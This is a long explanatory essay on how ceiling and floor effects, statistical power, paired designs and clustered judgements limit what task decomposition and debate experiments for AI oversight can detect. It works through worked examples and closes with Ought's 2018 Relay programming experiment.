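# Ceiling and floor effects in task decomposition experiments

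## What a decomposition experiment compares, and how easy or impossible tasks hide the difference

Task decomposition, also called factored cognition, means splitting a problem into parts that separate workers solve without seeing the whole. The workers can be people or AI models, and each has some limit, such as a short time, a small window of text or modest ability. A task decomposition experiment tests whether a group working this way solves problems, or checks proposed solutions, better than one worker without help.

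Researchers usually study decomposition alongside two related methods, amplification and debate. In amplification, a limited worker delegates subquestions to copies or assistants, so that the group can do more than the worker alone. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed using amplification to train AI models. A person answers a question by putting subquestions to several copies of a model, the model learns to imitate the resulting answers, and the process repeats with the improved model. In debate, two sides argue for different answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, designed debate as a zero-sum game between two AI agents, based on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

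Both papers start from the problem that developers often train an AI system by having people rate its work, but some work is too large for anyone to rate. Christiano and colleagues call such tasks "beyond human scale" and give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. If a person can still judge small pieces reliably, a method that turns one large judgement into many small ones would let that person supervise much larger tasks. Irving and colleagues support this hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge with an efficient checking procedure can settle the questions in the class NP, those whose answers come with a proof short enough to check, by checking answers directly. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a turn-limited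 game of Go.

People are not efficient procedures, and Irving and colleagues left it to experiment whether debate works with human judges. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their own tests used a hand-written algorithm to decompose tasks, and so gave no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

The question has become more pressing as AI agents take on research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that research on making AI systems safe contains many tasks that lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. They see two leading ways to train agents for such tasks: training on easier tasks and relying on the skill to carry over, or improving supervision, for example by decomposing the work into parts that people can check. They doubt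 that existing protocols, including debate, will be enough, because none has a good way to combine evidence that shares the same errors.

Experiments have had mixed results so far. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired stronger debaters with weaker judges and found that adding a critic helped the judge in three of five pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. They attribute the two null results to critics that were no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers. But finding no reliable difference doesn't show that none exists. How strongly a null result suggests that there is no difference depends partly on whether the test left room for one to appear.

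### The comparison

In the basic experiment, researchers take a set of questions whose answers they know and have workers answer them under a baseline, usually one worker or judge without the method. Comparable workers answer the same questions under a protocol, which is the arrangement being tested, such as a decomposition or a debate. The researchers then compare the shares of correct answers.

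Irving and colleagues ran an early version with images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small program that could see only a few pixels of each image. It named 59.4% of the digits correctly when given six pixels and no debate, and 88.9% when two agents argued by choosing which pixels to reveal. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Random guessing would get about 10% right, so both no-debate scores were well above chance and well below 100%, which left room to measure a large effect.

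These experiments need questions with known answers, but the methods are meant for questions that nobody can check. Researchers therefore weaken the judge. In 2019 the non-profit Ought asked people to choose between two answers to a question about a music review when they could read at most 650 characters. Two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead, had read the whole review, and neither could falsify a quotation from it. The experimenters knew which expert was honest, but the judge did not. In experiments with models, a weaker model often replaces the human judge.

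The choice of baseline also changes what a difference means. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared its protocol and debate with a judge who answered unaided, and separately with a judge who read arguments that two experts had written independently. Any kind of expert help could produce a gain over the unaided judge, but a gain over the second baseline has to come from the exchange between the experts. The second baseline is therefore a fairer test of whether debate adds anything, but it is likely to be stronger, which leaves less room for improvement.

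In *Confirmation bias* (2025), human participants received opposing arguments in one study and guided research suggestions in another. Neither group did better overall than people who just consulted a modern AI model. The paper concludes that helping human judges is hard, at least when the aim is to beat a model that is already highly accurate.

### Ceiling, floor and headroom

A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so close to the best attainable that an improvement cannot show. A floor effect occurs when scores in every condition are so close to zero or chance that a difference cannot show. Headroom is the distance between the baseline score and the best attainable score on the same tasks. Identifying either effect or calculating headroom from a percentage requires knowing how the questions work, because the attainable range is seldom 0 to 100.

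On questions with two options, a judge who knows nothing can expect to score 50% by guessing. Guessing also shrinks real gains. If a judge knows the answer to 20% of the questions and guesses at the rest, the expected score is 60%, and doubling the share of known answers to 40% raises it only to 70%. The floor can be higher when the judge must accept or reject somebody else's answer. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, one debater could solve 73.7% of its programming problems alone, so a judge who approved everything it wrote would be right about 74% of the time. For this reason, the researchers used a measure that gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers instead of plain accuracy.

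Flaws in the questions lower the ceiling. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of two-option questions, a perfect judge scores 95%. A judge who is right 85% of the time scores 81.5%, because the key marks some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct. That score seems to leave 18.5 points of headroom, but only 13.5 are attainable, and each one-point gain in true accuracy raises the score by only 0.9 points. Ambiguous questions also lower the ceiling. When two answers are equally defensible, even an excellent judge will match the key only about half the time, so a set with 10% of such questions has a ceiling near 95%.

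This is a practical worry for anyone designing a test in 2026. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks and found most of them "either saturated or noisily labeled". On a saturated benchmark, models already score close to the top. They used the hardest sets they could find, including a collection of programming problems that other researchers had rebuilt with better test cases.

### The same help at 2%, 50% and 95%

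Even with perfect questions, percentages compress differences near 0% and 100%. Log-odds do not, so they can show how large the compression is. The odds of success are the ratio of successes to failures, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a rate of 95% has log-odds of 2.94. The scale has no upper or lower limit.

If a protocol helps every worker equally by adding 0.5 to their log-odds of success, it multiplies their odds by about 1.65, whatever their starting odds.

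| Baseline | With the protocol | Gain in percentage points | Increase in successes | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.3% | 1.3 | 63% | 1% |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 | 24% | 24% |
| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 | 2% | 38% |

The help is identical in each row, but the gain in percentage points is more than six times as large in the middle as at 95%, and nearly ten times as large as at 2%. Adding a small amount h to the log-odds raises a success rate p by about h × p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and falls to zero as p approaches 0% or 100%.

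Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, derive a general version of this compression from measurement theory. If a scale has a maximum that no combination of influences can exceed, some function maps it onto an unbounded scale on which influences add. A fixed addition on the unbounded scale becomes a gain on the original scale that vanishes as the starting score nears the maximum. The compression follows from the limit itself, and the log-odds function is one of several possible choices. A real protocol may not add the same amount at every difficulty. Compression also affects how large a study must be, because a sample that would reveal a 12-point gain will usually miss a 2-point gain.

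The last two columns of the table can mislead in a different way, because a ratio of successes makes a small change look dramatic near the floor, and a ratio of failures does the same near the ceiling. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) tested three language models on 200 puzzles, in each of which the model had to find a short program that turns given inputs into given outputs. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved 5 puzzles directly and 15 when it first set itself intermediate goals. Decomposition tripled its successes, but it raised the model's score by only five percentage points and left 185 puzzles unsolved. A second model went from 15 solved puzzles to 20, and a third fell from 14 to 12.

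On the log-odds scale, the first model's change is large, about 1.15, which would raise a worker's accuracy from 50% to 76%. But each count comes from a single run, and different results on a few puzzles would change the comparison considerably. The paper concludes only that neither approach reached a useful accuracy with models that had no special training for these puzzles, and it then describes training some. That conclusion seems right when the accuracies are this close to zero.

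In the same work, a small trained solver was given every correct intermediate goal for one puzzle and still failed, apparently because it could not carry out some of the steps. A better plan along that route would also have scored zero. Yet a decomposer trained to suit that solver found a different route, one step shorter, that solved the puzzle. When no arrangement succeeds in an experiment, the result rules out only the arrangements tried with those particular solvers.

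### How an average dilutes a gain

So far, each row of the table has assumed that all questions are equally hard. Real question sets vary in difficulty, so the average score can fall near the middle of the scale even when most questions are so easy or so hard that decomposition can't change their scores.

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, every worker solves 60 and no worker solves another 20, with or without the protocol. On the remaining 20, lone workers succeed 40% of the time and workers using the protocol succeed 60% of the time, a gain of 20 points. The baseline score for the whole set is 60 plus 8, or 68%, and the score with the protocol is 60 plus 12, or 72%. The overall gain is only 4 points because it is averaged over all the questions, and the gain on four fifths of them is zero.

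The 68% score was 32 points short of 100%, but it could rise by only 12 because the other 20 points belonged to questions that nobody in the experiment could solve. Converting the overall scores to log-odds afterwards does not correct for this. The log-odds rise by 0.19 between 68% and 72%, but they rose by 0.81 on the questions whose results could change.

The mix of question difficulties affects the result more than the average baseline score. If every question in a set had a 68% chance of success, the protocol that adds 0.5 to the log-odds would raise the score to about 78%. The mixed set has the same 68% baseline, but the protocol would raise the contested fifth from 40% to 52% and the total by only 2.5 points. Two laboratories could therefore test the same protocol on sets with equal baseline scores and accurately report effects that differ by a factor of about four.

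Reporting results question by question, or at least by band of difficulty, shows where easy or impossible questions are hiding a difference. But researchers who report the gain only on questions where the protocol won will find a gain even if the protocol does nothing, because it will do better on some questions by chance. To avoid this, they need to sort the questions by difficulty using separate data, such as an earlier round of unaided attempts.

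### Does the effect really change with difficulty?

Once results are broken down by difficulty, the next question is whether decomposition helps more on hard tasks than on easy ones. Such a difference would be what statisticians call an interaction, where the effect of one factor (here the protocol) depends on the level of another (here difficulty). Psychologists have argued for decades about when an interaction in percentages is meaningful, and their arguments apply almost unchanged to decomposition experiments.

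Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered experiments in which people learn material under two conditions and then take a memory test after a short or a long delay. Loftus pointed out that a larger drop in the percentage of correct answers in one condition does not show that people in that condition forget faster, because forgetting concerns the information in memory, and nobody knows the curve connecting that information to the percentage correct. He drew four plausible curves for a single set of results. The difference in forgetting remained under two of them, disappeared under one, and reversed under the fourth.

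*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) compares two drivers who each cover 100 kilometres. One speeds up from 40 to 50 kilometres per hour and saves 30 minutes, while the other speeds up from 60 to 70 and saves about 14. The drivers save different amounts of time even though they increase their speed by the same amount. An interaction is called removable if a change of scale, such as from time to speed, can make it disappear.

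Choosing a different scale can reverse the conclusion. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan simulated a mentoring programme meant to stop employees from quitting. It cut the quitting rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The effect was much larger for on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger for remote workers as a proportion of the original quitting rate (76% against 30%) and in log-odds. All three descriptions are correct. They advise reporting several scales and choosing which one matters based on the decision at hand.

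The digit experiment of Irving and colleagues shows the same problem with real data. Debate raised the judge's accuracy by 37.0 percentage points when the judge saw four pixels and by 29.5 when it saw six. But it removed 71% of the judge's errors with four pixels and 73% with six, so by that measure it helped slightly more with six. The gain in percentage points is more useful to someone who wants the most additional correct answers, while the share of errors removed matters more for a system in which each remaining error does serious harm. Neither measure settles whether debate itself works better on the harder, four-pixel version.

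Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) show in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification* that the standard practice of fitting an ordinary linear model to yes-or-no outcomes can lead researchers to find interactions that do not exist. The rate of false findings is high when success rates are far from 50%. Scores capped at a maximum or minimum produce the same error. Repeating the study does not help, because the analysis returns the same wrong answer.

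Some patterns hold on any scale that keeps higher scores higher. For example, if a protocol helps on hard tasks and harms on easy ones, rescaling the scores cannot remove that reversal. This helps in assessing claims about strong models, such as the claim that additional AI agents are no longer worthwhile once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. If the extra agents merely help less above that level, the percentage scale may be responsible for part of the change, but it cannot explain the change if they reliably lower the score.

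In the difficult case between the two, a protocol helps on hard tasks and appears to do nothing on easy ones. No change of scale could remove that pattern either, but only if the effect on the easy tasks is exactly zero. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that tests run near chance or near the ceiling are "severely underpowered", meaning that they are unlikely to detect a real difference, and should not support a claim of no effect. Of the 100 psychology students and staff who completed their questionnaire, only four correctly identified a removable interaction.

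An equivalence test, a more formal way to check whether any difference is too small to matter, does not justify the claim of no effect either. Šimkovic and Träuble simulated groups with a fixed underlying difference and moved them toward the limit of the scale. In some cases, the test's result became both more biased and more certain as the ceiling or floor effect grew. The measured difference is small in those cases, but it is a mistake to infer that the underlying difference is small too.

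A ceiling does not automatically explain a disappointing result. In 2008 the psychologist Simone Schnall reported that people who had seen words about cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. A replication found no difference, and Schnall objected that too many of its participants had given the maximum rating for a difference to appear. Šimkovic and Träuble recount that when other researchers checked, the difference remained statistically insignificant, both when they left out the extreme ratings and when they used a model built for capped scores. One of these researchers simulated the replication with its ceiling and estimated that it still had a 70 to 84% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

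## How many questions and workers it takes to detect a modest gain

The replication of Schnall's study had an estimated statistical power of 70 to 84% for detecting the original effect. Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. It depends on the size of the difference, the number of questions and how much the scores vary by chance. Researchers can calculate it before they collect data. In decomposition experiments, where a single answer can take hours of work, whether a study is affordable often depends on this calculation.

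### Power and the two-group formula

Suppose that lone workers solve 70% of all questions of a certain kind, and that workers using a protocol solve 80%. A researcher tests each group on 100 of these questions to estimate their success rates. Both scores vary by chance, because some samples of questions are easier than others and workers do better on some attempts than on others. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score based on n questions, where p is the true success rate. Here it is 4.6 percentage points for the lone workers, 4.0 for the workers using the protocol and 6.1 for the difference between the two scores.

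Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if luck alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. To meet that standard, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 12 points in this example. The true gain is only 10 points, so the chance of detecting it in a study of this size, called the study's power, is about 38%.

Researchers usually aim for 80% power. An estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value only 20% of the time, so the true gain has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Squaring 2.80 gives about 7.85, the constant in the sample-size formula. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the general formula for comparing two groups. For success rates p1 and p2, it becomes:

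n per group = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

| Baseline | With the protocol | Gain in points | Sum of the two variances | Questions per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 20 | 0.400 | about 80 |
| 70% | 80% | 10 | 0.370 | about 290 |
| 70% | 75% | 5 | 0.398 | about 1,250 |
| 95% | 97% | 2 | 0.077 | about 1,500 |

Textbooks differ slightly on the formula. For the second row, the formula used here gives 291 questions, and the version in *Statistical primer*, a tutorial for medical researchers, gives 294. The size of the gain to be detected matters far more, because halving it roughly quadruples the required sample.

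Stricter standards also require more questions. Detecting the 5-point gain with 90% power takes about 1,670 questions per group. A researcher who tests five protocols and lowers the significance threshold to 1% for each, to limit the overall chance of a false positive, needs about 1,860 per group for 80% power.

### Why the sample grows near the ceiling

The required sample is larger in the last row of the table than in the row above, even though scores near the ceiling vary less. The sum of the two variances falls to about a fifth of its value in the row above, but the gain shrinks from 5 points to 2. The formula divides by the square of the gain, which falls further, to about a sixth.

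A 2-point gain is easier to detect from a baseline of 95% than in the middle of the scale, where detecting a rise from 50% to 52% would take about 9,800 questions per group. But the same help produces a smaller gain near the ceiling, so its effect is harder to detect there. Detecting the gain from a protocol that adds 0.5 to every worker's log-odds takes about 250 questions per group when the baseline is 50%, about 1,700 when it is 95% and about 2,500 when it is 2%. For a small amount of help h, substituting the approximate gain h × p × (1 − p) into the formula gives a sample of about 15.7 / (h² × p × (1 − p)). This sample grows without limit as p approaches 0% or 100%, because the squared gain shrinks faster than the variance.

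*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated the minimum detectable difference for popular language tests of the time. This is the smallest true difference that a study of a given size has a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting. One test had 147 questions, and the best model scored 94.5%. The minimum detectable difference was 5.26 points, so a new model would have needed a true accuracy of almost 100% for the test to reliably show an improvement. Another test had 1,821 questions and a best score of 97.2%. Its minimum detectable difference was 1.02 points, but papers claiming a new record had reported an average improvement of 0.57 points.

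### Using the same questions in both conditions

Much of the luck in a two-group study comes from the questions, since one group may draw an easier set. Researchers can remove this luck by using the same questions in both conditions. Each question then has one of four outcomes: both conditions get it right, both get it wrong, only the protocol gets it right, or only the baseline does. The last two outcomes are called discordant pairs. The standard analysis, McNemar's test, uses only the discordant pairs to test whether they favour one condition by more than luck would explain.

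*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, approximates the variance of the measured gain as the share of discordant pairs divided by the number of questions. Detecting a gain of g then takes about 7.85 × d / g² questions, where d is the share of discordant pairs. If 15% of pairs are discordant, a 5-point gain takes about 470 questions. Of the 70 or so discordant pairs, the protocol would be right on about 47 and the baseline on about 23.

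That is far fewer than the 1,250 questions per group in the table, because the same questions tend to be hard in both conditions. If answers in the two conditions agreed no more often than chance, success rates of 70% and 75% would make 40% of pairs discordant, and the paired study would also need about 1,250 questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the reduction from pairing in 40 comparisons between language models on public tests. The unpaired calculation required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

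Pairing usually helps less in experiments with people. Someone who has worked on a question alone will remember it, so a different person has to answer it under the protocol. Differences between the two people then produce discordant pairs unrelated to the protocol.

Kotawala also found that users of common statistical software can easily plan a paired study with about half the questions it needs. A paired study needs 1,028 questions to detect a difference between 65% and 60% when the correlation between the two sets of answers is 0.30. A user who takes the unpaired sample size from any of three widely used formulas or programs and multiplies it by one minus the correlation gets 515, because this adjustment leaves out the variance of one of the two conditions. The software itself is correct. Kotawala does not claim to know how often this mistake occurs in published studies.

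### Questions that everybody or nobody solves

Questions that workers always solve, or never solve, cannot produce discordant pairs. In the hypothetical set from the previous section, only 20 of the 100 questions were contested, and the protocol raised success on those from 40% to 60%. If each attempt is independent, those 20 questions would produce about 10 discordant pairs, 7 favoring the protocol and 3 favoring the baseline. A paired study with this mix of questions would need about 510 to detect the overall gain of 4 points. About 100 of them would be contested, and a study that used only contested questions would also need about 100, because the other 410 add to the cost but provide no information.

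In a two-group study, very easy and very hard questions make a gain harder to detect, because one group may happen to draw more of the easy ones. Detecting a rise from 68% to 72% correct would take about 2,060 questions per group.

A low share of discordant pairs can make a small gain easier to detect. In the video audit, two methods that rarely disagreed had a smaller minimum detectable difference than two that often did, so a 3.0-point gain from one kind of change was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another. But the gain can't exceed the share of discordant pairs, so if the protocol and the baseline disagree on only 2% of questions, the protocol can gain at most 2 points.

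When there are very few discordant pairs, the approximate formula becomes unreliable and researchers need an exact calculation. With five discordant pairs, even a protocol that wins all five does not reach significance, because luck would produce a result that one-sided about 6% of the time. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether language models treat groups of people fairly, gives exact figures for slightly larger numbers. With nine discordant pairs, a study has 80% power only if one side can be expected to win 91% of them. Detecting a three-to-one split with the same power takes about 30 discordant pairs. A decomposition experiment with 50 questions would reach that number only if the two conditions disagreed on 60% of them.

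### Repeated judgements

All the figures so far hold only if each answer is a separate piece of evidence. Experimenters often break this condition, for example by asking ten people to judge the same question or one person to judge 25 questions. A confusing question will mislead many of its judges, and a careless judge will do badly on many questions. Statisticians call such a group of related answers a cluster.

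The design effect measures how much clustering increases the variance of an estimate. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same cluster. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would provide the same precision.

Suppose that 50 judges in one condition answer 25 questions each, and that ρ, the correlation between answers from the same judge, is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 1,250 answers are worth about 370 independent ones. If 250 judges answered five questions each, the design effect would be 1.4 and the same number of answers would be worth about 890. If every judge works in both conditions, some of this loss disappears, since a careless judge lowers both scores. The design effect then depends on whether a judge who gains from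 the protocol on one question also tends to gain on others.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how groups of related questions affect the standard error of AI models' scores on three tests. One test asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. Accounting for the shared passages made its standard error about three times as large, so the questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

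Even a tiny correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. Kotawala examined a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, an average of about 860 per subject. Two neighbouring models on its leaderboard differed by 6.6 points, and detecting that gap seemed to require only 432 questions. But the gap came mostly from a few subjects. With a correlation of only 0.036 within subjects, the design effect was 31.5 and the number of questions needed rose to 13,621, more than the test contains. Fourteen clusters are too few to estimate such a correlation precisely, and Kotawala presents the result as a check on how fragile the ranking is. Still, it shows how a protocol that helps only with physics, for example, could seem to have a well-established general benefit.

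### More questions or more judges?

Adding judges to each question reduces the random error from judges, but not the random error from the choice of questions. If ten people judge each of 125 questions and ρ is 0.4, their 1,250 answers carry as much information as about 270 independent ones. A thousand judges per question would raise that to only about 310.

So when new questions are inexpensive, adding them is better than repeating old ones. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions of widely varying difficulty. Having each model answer every question ten times lowers the minimum detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.5. Under the same assumptions, having each model answer 1,980 different questions once would lower it to about 4. Repeats still make sense for AI workers if the researcher has run out of good questions, because running a model again usually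 costs less than writing a hard question and verifying its answer.

An experiment needs more judges when judges respond differently to the thing under test. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) separated several sources of variation in about 350,000 scores that AI models gave to the answers of other AI systems. Judges disagreed about which systems were better, and adding questions could not average out that disagreement. On one popular test, two judges scoring 30 questions were as reliable as one judge scoring 77, and a single judge could not reach a slightly higher standard of reliability with any number of questions. The problem almost disappeared when judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each one.

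Anand's figures may not apply to debate, where a judge normally chooses between two answers, but the reasoning does. If debate helps some people and confuses others, an experiment with five judges and a thousand questions gives a precise result for those five people, but estimating the effect on judges in general requires more judges.

The balance also shifts when no single answer is correct. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated ratings of offensive and toxic comments, where reasonable people disagree and the aim is to measure the spread of opinion. They found that five to ten ratings per comment were often too few, and that a fixed budget could be better spent on fewer comments with as many as 100 ratings each. This applies to decomposition experiments that ask people to rate the quality of an essay or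 a plan, but much less to those with an answer key.

Experiments with human raters have often used too few questions and too few workers to detect a modest gain. In a survey of 2019 conference papers, Card and colleagues found that 69% of the experiments used at most 100 items and that the most common number of ratings per item was three. With the variation typical of such data, an experiment with three raters and 100 items could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale.

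### What a study costs

In a protocol where one worker splits a question into parts, others split those parts further, and so on, each question might need a tree of 30 tasks. If each task takes ten minutes, one answer takes five hours of work. The 1,250 questions needed to detect a rise from 70% to 75% would then take 6,250 hours, which is about three years of full-time work for one person and would cost $125,000 at $20 an hour. The workers would complete 37,500 tasks, but the study would get only 1,250 data points, because each tree produces one answer.

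If lone workers get ten minutes per question, the baseline adds only about 210 hours. Giving them the five hours per question used in the tree would make the comparison fair but double the total hours of work.

Larger gains take far fewer questions and hours to detect. The 80 questions needed for a 20-point gain would take 400 hours under the protocol. Studies that use decomposition trees have tended to be small. For example, Ought's 2020 experiment on judging arguments one step at a time had 49 trees. With 49 independent questions per group and a baseline of 60%, the smallest detectable difference is about 24 points.

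Researchers can reduce the hours needed by pairing, which cuts the 1,250 questions to 470, or 2,350 hours, if only 15% of pairs are discordant. When the baseline takes little time per question, they can also give it more questions than the protocol. With five baseline questions for every protocol question, the protocol needs only about 720 to detect the 5-point gain, and the total falls from about 6,460 hours to about 4,200.

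Screening out easy questions can save even more. A paired study using the hypothetical set with 60% easy questions needed about 510 questions, or 2,550 hours under the protocol. Five lone attempts at each question would take 425 hours and identify nearly all the easy ones. Dropping them leaves about 204 questions and 1,020 hours of protocol work. The researcher should then collect new baseline answers for the comparison, since the screening answers determined which questions stayed in.

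Dropping the questions that no lone worker solved is riskier. Some may be impossible for everyone, but decomposition may make others solvable. A small trial of the protocol can help tell them apart, if the researcher leaves the trial results out of the final comparison. Dropping questions also means that the final result will show how much the protocol helps on questions like those that remain, not on the original mix.

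### How small studies exaggerate

*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), which tested ways of storing an AI model's memories, found a difference of 0.009 on its scale, but with 172 items it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.009 would have taken 10 to 15 times as many items, so the paper reports a null result consistent with either no effect or one too small for the study to detect.

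Researchers sometimes calculate a study's power from the difference they observed. Gan advises against this, as do Card and colleagues, because the calculation only restates the significance test. A study that misses significance will nearly always seem to have had low power. A better calculation starts from the smallest gain that would matter in practice. Even with high power, showing that there is no meaningful gain takes an equivalence test.

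Underpowered studies overstate the gain when they do find one. Suppose the true rates are 70% and 75% and a researcher tests 100 questions in each group. Power is about 12%. The observed gain must be about 12 points to reach significance, so every significant gain is more than twice the true one, and the average is about 15 points. If journals publish only the significant results, readers will conclude that the protocol's gain is about three times its true size.

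Statistically significant results exaggerate the true effect more as power falls. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a simulation by Andrew Gelman and John Carlin of a study with 6% power. Its significant results overstated the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% had the wrong sign, so a harmful treatment would look helpful or the reverse.

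The error can then make the next study too small. A researcher who believes the 15-point gain would calculate that about 120 questions per group are enough to confirm it. If the true gain is 5 points, a study of that size has only about a 14% chance of detecting it. Its likely failure would look like evidence against the protocol, even though the protocol works and the first study only overestimated the gain.

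### Current guidance

Miller recommends, among other things, publishing a standard error with every score, adjusting it for clusters, comparing models question by question, and calculating power in advance. His formula gives 969 questions for a typical paired comparison with a 3-point difference, and he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000.

Official guidance now gives similar advice but sets no minimum. *Best Practice* (2026) was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. It advises evaluators to use power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of questions, to balance power against cost, and to report uncertainty. It also warns that tests that are too easy or too hard are "not useful for comparing models". The document covers automatically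 graded tests of AI models and excludes studies of how much AI helps people, so it doesn't directly address experiments with human judges.

In *New Report*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks evaluators to decide first whether their score is about accuracy on the particular questions in a test or on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population has a larger margin of error, because the margin also accounts for chance in which questions ended up in the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the test but not on the wider population. Claims that decomposition works are nearly always about the wider population, so they need the larger margin.

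*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind this advice, recommends statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI system. These models can separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question, which helps a researcher choose between adding new questions and collecting repeated answers. They require more assumptions than a simple average, but evaluators can check some of these against the data.

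Researchers still fall well short of the guidance. In an audit of 628 papers, Anand found that fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other recent work that found typical reported standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. A researcher who planned a study using standard errors that far off would need roughly three to six times as many questions as they calculated.

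## 2018 and 2019: human experiments on tasks too large to finish

Ought began testing decomposition with groups of people in the second half of 2018. Until then it had mostly built software and tried informal experiments with one user at a time. That July, Ought (2018) planned to recruit about five participants and measure how much harder a task becomes when each worker sees only one piece of it than when one person does the whole breakdown. The experiments it ran that autumn were larger and looser than this plan, and most of their tasks ended without an answer.

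### Relay: programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran an experiment for Ought called Relay, in which people took turns working on a programming problem. The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 paper on amplification. He wanted to know how much a team slows down when no one can work for more than ten minutes, and how the slowdown depends on the length of a turn. He thought that ten-second turns seemed impossible and that two-week turns seemed much easier.

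The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a short program. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player read the problem, made notes in a shared document and wrote code in a shared editor. After ten minutes, a new player took over the notes and code. The chain ended when somebody found the correct answer, which the website could check. A new player might need most of a turn to understand a hard problem, so the design relied on earlier players leaving small, self-contained pieces of work.

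A total of 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in all and solved four. Only 25 of the problems had a chain of more than five people. At the end of 2018, Ought counted 281 turns, or about seven per problem.

One chain of players solved a problem called Prize Strings in three turns, each building quickly on the last. On another problem, seven people made significant progress but didn't finish. After 13 turns on a third, the answer was wrong by only one hundred-millionth, which still counted as a failure. A score that gave credit for partial progress would have distinguished the last two chains from the ones that made no progress.

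In the longest chain, 41 players worked on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made substantial progress, but one line of their program set the entry for a number's first digit to "false" when it should have been "true". The mistake was still there when the last player finished, and by then the program was too large for anyone to find it easily in ten minutes.

One player recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading them sometimes took the whole turn. The player made the most progress when a previous player had left a well-defined job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that didn't require understanding the whole problem. Ought noticed that players did better when they spent part of their turn preparing for the next person, wrote tests for each part of the program and kept a list of tasks.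 It also found that people needed several turns to learn to work this way, and most volunteers played only a few.

### Too little time per problem

Forty-eight hours of work on 40 problems averages 72 minutes each. Goldhaber and Owain Evans, who advised the project, estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and they expected the relay to be substantially slower. Even if passing work between players had only doubled the time, many of the problems would have needed more work than they received.

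We can roughly estimate how much this matters with a simple model in which lone players' times are spread evenly between 20 and 90 minutes, every problem gets the same amount of work, and the relay slows every problem by the same factor.

| Time the relay needs, compared with one person | Problems solved out of 40, with 72 minutes each | Problems solved out of 40, with 144 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
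| The same | 30 | 40 |
| Twice as long | 9 | 30 |
| Three times as long | 2 | 16 |
| Four times as long | 0 | 9 |

Goldhaber's players solved four problems, which in this model means the relay took between two and three times as long as one person. This estimate is very rough. But the bottom row shows a floor effect. With 72 minutes per problem, a relay that takes four times as long as one person gets the same score as a relay that could never solve anything. With twice the time, the first relay would solve about nine problems.

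The actual hours were spread less evenly than in the model. The 41-player chain took nearly seven hours, which left an average of about 63 minutes for each of the other problems. Fifteen problems had five players or fewer, so they got at most 50 minutes of work each. Four problems were solved in all, so at least 11 of these 15 were left unsolved after less time than many lone players would have needed.

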